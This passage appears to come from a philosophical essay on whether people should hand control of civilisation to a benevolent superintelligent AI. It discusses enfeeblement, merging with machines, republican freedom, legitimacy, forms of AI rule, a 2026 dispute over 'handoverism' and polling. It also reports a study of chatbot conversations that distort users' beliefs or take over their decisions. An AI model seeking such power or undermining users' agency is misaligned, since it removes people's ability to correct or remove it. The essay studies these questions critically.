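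The comparison closely matches the stipulated case, and the preference is easy to share. But Yudkowsky offers two remedies. The first is to keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field, and the second is to create human-level minds with a different emotional makeup, who would not feel overshadowed. If the second would work, the need to be needed is a feature of human psychology and not something every good life requires, which weakens the claim that human control has value in itself. Yudkowsky also doesn't reject superintelligence altogether. He wants the first one to lack consciousness, if possible, so that humans can grow in intelligence and then decide for themselves what other minds to create.

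### Skill and purpose when effort is unnecessary

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more worried about how people would change. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that about 100 billion people have lived and have spent around a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilization could continue. They had to, because only human minds could put the knowledge to use. Once machines can do so, the practical reason to learn disappears, and people may lose both their skills and the will to acquire new ones. Russell calls this enfeeblement, and compares the people it affects to the passengers on the endless cruise in the film *WALL-E*. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) traces this picture back to fiction such as E. M. Forster's story about a Machine that supplies people's needs until they can't live without it.

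Much of this fear is instrumental. Helpless people would be in serious trouble if the machines failed, and people who understood nothing could not tell whether the machines were serving them well. The stipulation that AI secures human welfare removes both dangers. That leaves the idea that an incapable person has a worse life even when nothing goes wrong, and whether this is true depends on the skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in any important sense. Krook's examples of critical thinking and caring for other people are more troubling, because someone who lost these abilities would struggle to form aims or friendships at all.

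Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less worried. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He says he enjoys activities with no economic value, such as swimming and video games, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships.

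This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people need to excel, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's point about being needed. An average village doctor today knows that her patients would be worse off without her, but if a sufficiently capable AI were available, they might be better off without her. Friendship is much safer, because people want a particular friend's company and would not trade it for that of someone more accomplished.

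In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes a world in which machines do all the jobs from one in which effort is unnecessary even outside work. In the second, a drug could replace exercise, knowledge could go straight into the brain, and an AI might raise children better than their parents. Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake would survive. He thinks purpose would be harder to keep, but people could adopt goals that by definition require their own effort, as a mountaineer wants to climb the mountain and not just be at the top. They could also give each other purposes, for example by wanting a song written by a friend even if a machine could write a better one.

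An AI that deliberately left problems for people to solve would be less satisfying. In *David Udell's Shortform*, Udell objects that a mathematical discovery is hardly pioneering if the AI had to take care not to spoil it, and that fighting a danger is not practical benevolence if the AI left it in place at one's own request. This objection is convincing for discovery and rescue, which people value largely because somebody needs the result, but it doesn't apply to mountaineering or songwriting.

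The philosopher John Danaher proposes a society built around pursuits of this kind. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of work but worries that automation will turn people into passive recipients of benefits. To avoid this, he favors a life of games. He uses Bernard Suits's broad definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players would develop real skills and friendships, although little outside the game would depend on who won.

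Danaher's proposal shows how much personal agency people could keep without any control over civilization. Professional chess players already devote their lives to something with few outside consequences, and nobody thinks that this alone makes their lives go badly. Some people will still find the proposal disappointing because they want their efforts to matter outside a game.

### Merging with machines

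Danaher's other option is for humans to merge with technology until they can keep up with AI. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, hope for something like this. Its main advantage over games is that people could keep acting in the wider world. But Danaher ranks it lower, partly because the technology is speculative and partly because enhanced people might still have to compete for work.

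Yudkowsky's hope that humans will gradually grow into Minds is a version of the same idea. A reader commenting on *Amputation of Destiny* objects that people would want to grow at different speeds, and that the first to become Minds could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. A speed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it.

Even if everyone could merge with AI at once, the result might not have human agency. Nozick also imagined a machine that turns people into whatever they would like to be, provided they remain themselves. A merger would have to meet the same condition, and the person's own judgement would have to keep making a difference. If an implant offers advice that its owner weighs and sometimes rejects, the owner is still in charge. But if the implant makes every decision and produces a feeling of having decided, the person has handed control to an AI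 inside their head. The combined being might be extremely powerful, but it would act the same way without the human part.

Real cases would probably fall between these. A child's judgement also gives way to very different adult judgement, and people don't usually think of growing up as losing control to somebody else. A slow merger in which people understood and endorsed each change could be similar. But people who declined to merge would live under those who had merged, much as they would have lived under AI.

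### Evidence from a nursing home and from chatbots

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested the effects of giving residents of a Connecticut nursing home a little more control. One group heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, and received some choices and a plant to look after. The other group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. The first group improved significantly more in alertness, active participation and general sense of wellbeing.

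The study's design was weak. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose two floors with similar residents and gave each floor a different treatment, and the happiness results cover only 45 people. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that any other difference between the floors, such as the staff or the sunlight, could have affected the outcome.

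Much of the study's fame comes from a follow-up 18 months later, when 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Langer and Rodin first reported a highly significant difference (z = 3.14), but they had miscalculated. Green (2014) gives the corrected z-score as 1.74 (p of about 0.08), which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. In a group this small, death rates of 15 and 30 percent are compatible with either a large benefit or none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the intervention had no true effect on mortality.

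Later research modestly supports the link with wellbeing. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* pooled eight studies and found that residents who felt more controlled had slightly lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.16. The correlation was −0.28 for psychological wellbeing and close to zero for physical wellbeing.

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to look for losses of agency in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The models classified the conversations by whether Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to express their values.

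Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

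The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted or made judgments against their own values. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and the study covers one company's product and has four authors, two of whom work for that company. Still, it suggests that people often like giving up control at the time, and that their approval is weak evidence that they have lost nothing.

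Neither study measures control of civilization. Sharma and colleagues count even a prisoner as empowered, in their sense, if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values. People who have lost control of civilization to AI that secures their welfare could therefore easily qualify.

Neither study could show that agency has intrinsic value. The nursing-home experiment measured the effects of control, such as alertness and a sense of wellbeing. To isolate any further value, researchers would have to compare people who differed in control but in none of its effects, and they would then find no difference in the questionnaire answers. Ratings and regrets show only what people like or wish they had done. A user who regrets a message may regret the lost relationship, the lost control or both.

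### Dignity instead of welfare

In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI, the Vatican grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his image, and denies that dignity depends on abilities or achievements. On this view, a person whom AI outperforms at everything has as much dignity as before. The Vatican also holds that only humans are morally responsible agents, and that AI should support human judgement without replacing it.

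On this view, agency matters because of what people are, whether or not exercising it makes their lives go better, so guaranteeing their welfare would not answer the objection to disempowerment. But if people can't lose their dignity, disempowerment can't take it from them. The objection must then be that handing control to AI fails to respect their dignity, or that people who agree to it are abandoning their own responsibilities. Someone without the Vatican's religious beliefs could raise the same objection, but would need another reason why those responsibilities can't be given away.

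## Self-government and freedom from a benevolent master

People can object to AI rule without relying on religion, and without claiming that it would make anyone's life go worse. In political philosophy, republicans (no relation to the American party) think it is bad to have a master, even a kind one. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). Applied to AI, his argument runs:

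1. People are unfree when someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power goes unused.
2. A kindly master still has that power.
3. An AI that humans can't check or remove is such a master.
4. So people living under that AI are unfree, however well it treats them.

Pettit calls this condition domination. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he illustrates it with Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything, but the law and custom of the time allow him to stop her whenever he likes. Pettit concludes that she isn't free, because she acts only with Torvald's permission.

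The conclusion that people under AI rule are unfree does not show that their unfreedom is bad in itself. Much of Pettit's case against domination is instrumental. People who escape it no longer have to worry about what a master might do or keep him happy, and they can deal with others as equals. A reliably benevolent AI that ignored flattery would also spare people both the worry and the need to please. They would still be one another's equals and would rank below only the AI.

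### Does unused power make people unfree?

Pettit defends the first premise with an image from Isaiah Berlin, who compared freedom to having open doors. Berlin insisted that all the doors must be open, not just the one a person wants to use. Otherwise prisoners could free themselves by no longer wanting to leave. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit adds that charming the guard doesn't make prisoners free either, because a door that stays open only while the guard feels friendly isn't really open.

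Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power reduces freedom only if it makes interference more probable. In *Liberty and Domination* (2008), Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but hates the idea and lives in a cave instead. Kramer thinks it would be absurd to call the neighbours unfree. If he is right, a benevolent AI need not make anyone less free, since by assumption there is no chance that it will mistreat people. People might even become freer, because the AI could protect them from criminals and tyrants.

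Neither example quite fits. The AI governs, whereas the giant leaves his neighbours alone, and it would not respond to charm as the guard does. The two sides disagree about whether a guarantee that rests entirely on the ruler's character is good enough. In the thought experiment, that character is stipulated to be as reliable as possible, so Pettit's premise is more convincing about any AI that people might actually build than about the imagined one.

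Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). A large enough group of people could always band together and overpower an individual. No constitution can rule this out, because constitutions work only while enough people uphold them. So if unchecked power is enough to make people unfree, nobody has ever been free.

Republican theorists can answer that domination comes in degrees. Millions of people would have to coordinate to oppress someone, and the victim could look for allies among them. A single AI with overwhelming power would face neither obstacle. This reply supports the more modest claim that people under AI rule would be less free than citizens of a working democracy. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that people in dictatorships would lose freedom, because they already have a master, usually one worse than a benevolent AI.

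### Would the AI be the master?

Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so a snowstorm that keeps people indoors isn't their master. An AI that pursued goals and ran a society would probably count as an agent whether or not it was conscious, since Pettit and Christian List count companies and states as agents in *Group Agency* (2011). A master is harder to find in gradual disempowerment, where many competing AI systems could push people out of power without any one system being in charge, so that people lose self-government without coming under anyone's rule.

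The AI's developers might instead be the real masters. If a company could secretly redirect the AI, a few humans would still rule everyone else. That would be a familiar kind of domination, and arguably worse than rule by the AI. But in the stipulated case the developers have lost control too, like founders who wrote a constitution that nobody could amend.

An AI might also have no discretion to abuse, because its designers made it unable to do anything except serve people's interests. In *Republicanism*, Pettit objects to power that nothing forces to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects, an objection that might not apply to this AI. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he asks instead whether those people control the power. He imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, telling the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice.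 The drinker is still in control when the friend refuses to return it at once. People who permanently handed power to an AI would not have this control, because they could not get the power back with any amount of notice.

Fixed rules also risk locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans, which the Forethought essay that favours handing control to AIs warns against. The essay proposes AIs that revise their moral views through reflection, but this would give AIs back the discretion that the rules were meant to remove.

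### Ruling another people well

Some people argue separately that a people, as a group, is wronged when others rule it, even if they rule it well. Individuals could have excellent legal protection from a ruler and still have no part in ruling. Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for Philippine independence from the United States, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. In the usual version of the remark, he added that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. That reason is instrumental, and it would not apply if the foreign government were permanently good.

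Newfoundland is a rare case of a people giving up self-government voluntarily. In 1933, with the dominion close to bankruptcy, its legislature asked Britain to take over. From 1934, a governor and six appointed commissioners ran it without elections. They improved health care, and wartime spending later brought jobs. When Newfoundlanders voted on their future in June 1948, only 14 percent chose to keep the commission. About 45 percent wanted their own government back and 41 percent wanted to join Canada. Joining Canada won the runoff in July. Most voters chose elected government even though their unelected rulers had performed tolerably, but some may have done so because they expected to be richer as Canadians.

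In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonial rule wrongs people because it denies them equal and reciprocal terms of political association, regardless of how it otherwise treats them. A benevolent AI that ruled without giving people a say would also deny them equal terms. But colonialism is so offensive partly because the colonisers falsely claimed that their subjects were unfit to govern themselves, whereas an AI's claim to govern better might be true. Humanity has also never governed itself as a single people, so AI rule would end only the self-government of the particular peoples who have it.

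### Authority that serves the people who obey it

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate when obeying it helps people follow the reasons they already have better than they would by judging for themselves. Drivers who want to arrive safely, for example, should obey a traffic officer who can see the whole junction. This resembles Alexander's idea of the state as a service provider, but Raz applies his test separately to each person and subject. A pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to a regulator who knows less about a particular drug. If an AI understood every subject better than everyone, few such exceptions would remain, and it could have more authority than any state has had.

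Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An AI might pick a better spouse for someone than that person would, and still have no authority to make the choice.

Opponents of AI rule need politics to be like marriage in this respect, and Raz gives them little help. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), he and Avishai Margalit defend a people's right to govern itself mainly on the ground that this serves its members' interests, which the group is usually best placed to judge. But a superintelligence might judge them better. The exception also fits voters less easily than someone choosing a spouse, because a voter mostly lives with what other people decided. A defender of self-government therefore has to explain why sharing in a decision is valuable even to someone who hardly affects it.

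### Rule that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that algocracy, or rule by algorithms, threatens the legitimacy of government even when the results are good. He says that legitimate government requires procedures that people can understand and take part in, and that algorithms increasingly make decisions nobody can follow.

Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. As he puts it to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher considers ways of living with algocracy, such as making the systems more transparent or enhancing human minds, but doubts they would be enough.

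People already accept many decisions they don't understand. Few patients could explain how their medicine works, and few voters how a central bank sets interest rates. But other people do understand these things, and they can question the experts or replace them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears this will change and predicts that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. An AI could offer simple explanations, but people might have no way to tell whether these were its real reasons. They could still judge it by its results, which would satisfy a welfarist. Danaher thinks that isn't enough, because people would have no part in the decisions.

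### Mandate, contestability and exit

These arguments suggest three tests for any form of AI rule: whether people agreed to it (mandate), whether they can challenge and overturn its decisions (contestability), and whether they can leave or end it (exit).

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). It would be somewhat smarter than humans, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots, and it would prevent dangerous technologies and abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel gives it a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and wants it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals. People could therefore contest its decisions to some extent, but the Nanny itself would judge what most people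 would oppose. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to humans.

Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broader. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A world dictator, a superintelligent AI or a democratic world government could all qualify. A democratic singleton could meet the tests of mandate and contestability, but nobody could escape it by moving abroad, so exit would have to mean changing the government from within.

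Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the five forms of AI rule that Alexander describes: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The models that the names evoke would do very differently on the tests:

- **Kemalist AI:** Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and repeatedly removed elected governments. An AI in that role would leave most politics to people, who could contest everything except its interventions.
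- **President Claude:** An AI that held office as a human president does, with elections and a fixed term, could pass all the tests. It would hardly be a handover in the permanent sense.
- **Parliament of Angels:** Several benevolent AIs could check one another, but this would not give people any power to check them.
- **Night Watchman:** A night-watchman state only protects people from force, theft and fraud. People under an AI of this kind could govern most of their common life, but they might be unable to dismiss the watchman.
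- **God:** People could approve this AI at the start, and would have no means of contesting or ending its rule afterwards.

A republican could therefore accept some arrangements that count as "AI rule". The republican objection is to losing any means of correcting the ruler, and it has little to do with whether the official who signs the laws is human.

### Could a free vote authorize a permanent handover?

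Suppose well-informed adults worldwide voted freely and 80 percent chose permanent AI rule. Thomas Hobbes thought people could authorize a sovereign whom they could not later dismiss. In *On Liberty* (1859), however, John Stuart Mill denied that an individual could validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

The other 20 percent have a stronger complaint than the losers of an ordinary election, who can hope to win the next one. Zhou holds that the permanent losers would owe the AI no allegiance. Even a unanimous vote would leave out future generations. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if people could give themselves away, they could not give away their children.

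A supporter of handover can reply that refusing also binds people who have no vote, and might leave them to suffer wars and diseases that the AI would have prevented. But later generations can usually reverse a refusal, which they can't do with a permanent handover. This favours a mandate that each generation has to renew. Renewal would be a real choice only if people could still run a society without the AI, and if the AI didn't use its powers of persuasion to win every vote. A free vote could plausibly authorize a long delegation on those terms, but it is much harder to see how it could authorize a permanent one.

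### The dispute of November 2026

These questions reached a much wider audience in November 2026. On 11 November, Teslo wrote that she found it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover. Five days later, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism".

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Scoop* (2026), that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, including his statement in a February interview that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Rival executives had already criticised such ideas. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam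 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination. He complained that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report.

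Taken literally, Amodei's statement puts him on the republican side of the argument, since he rejects the trade even when AI would govern more efficiently. It also fits an earlier remark, which Mills reports, that people will often want to keep control even where AI would decide better. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams doesn't believe it, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Some of the evidence against Amodei is weak. An old company slide, for example, describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but Mowshowitz doubts it had full corporate approval.

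The distinction between governing and completing tasks is sound for a single task that people can take back, but becomes less clear as tasks accumulate or grow in scope. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what could be described as a task, but it is also a large part of governing.

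### What the public wants

The most direct evidence about public opinion is a poll by Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies present as successes. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two thirds rejected a future in which people would live like well-cared-for "pet dogs", blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control.

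Teslo (*Building an unpopular world*, 28 November 2026) reports that 68 percent of respondents to the same poll wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Koenfucius, apparently describing that last question, says the AI in it was benevolent and prevented harm.

Other American polls point the same way, but they don't measure whether people object to benevolent rule by AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but people can want an off switch purely for safety. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival,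 which is a fear of harmful AI.

Support seems much higher among people who work on AI safety. Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 percent covers those outside the AI companies, according to Parekh, and she thinks the share is higher among core staff inside them. But the estimate is her impression from conversations, not a survey result, and it includes people who are only resigned to a handover, so it isn't comparable to the Blue Rose figures.

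Even the Blue Rose results are weak evidence that control has value in itself. Respondents who fear AI may not have believed in the happy future described. The comparison to "pet dogs" is also humiliating, and people might object to that more than to the loss of control. Wording can affect answers a lot. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) notes that 37 percent chose the middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one in a general question about AI. A better test would describe two lives, one under human government and one under AI, that were otherwise equally good, and ask what difference people saw between them.

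Even a perfect poll could not show whether the majority was right, since majorities have at times approved of serious injustices. Public opinion matters more directly to consent. If most Americans reject even a benevolent AI ruler, anyone who installed one now would act against their will, whether or not it made them better off. But Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, and a handover would also need everyone else's agreement.
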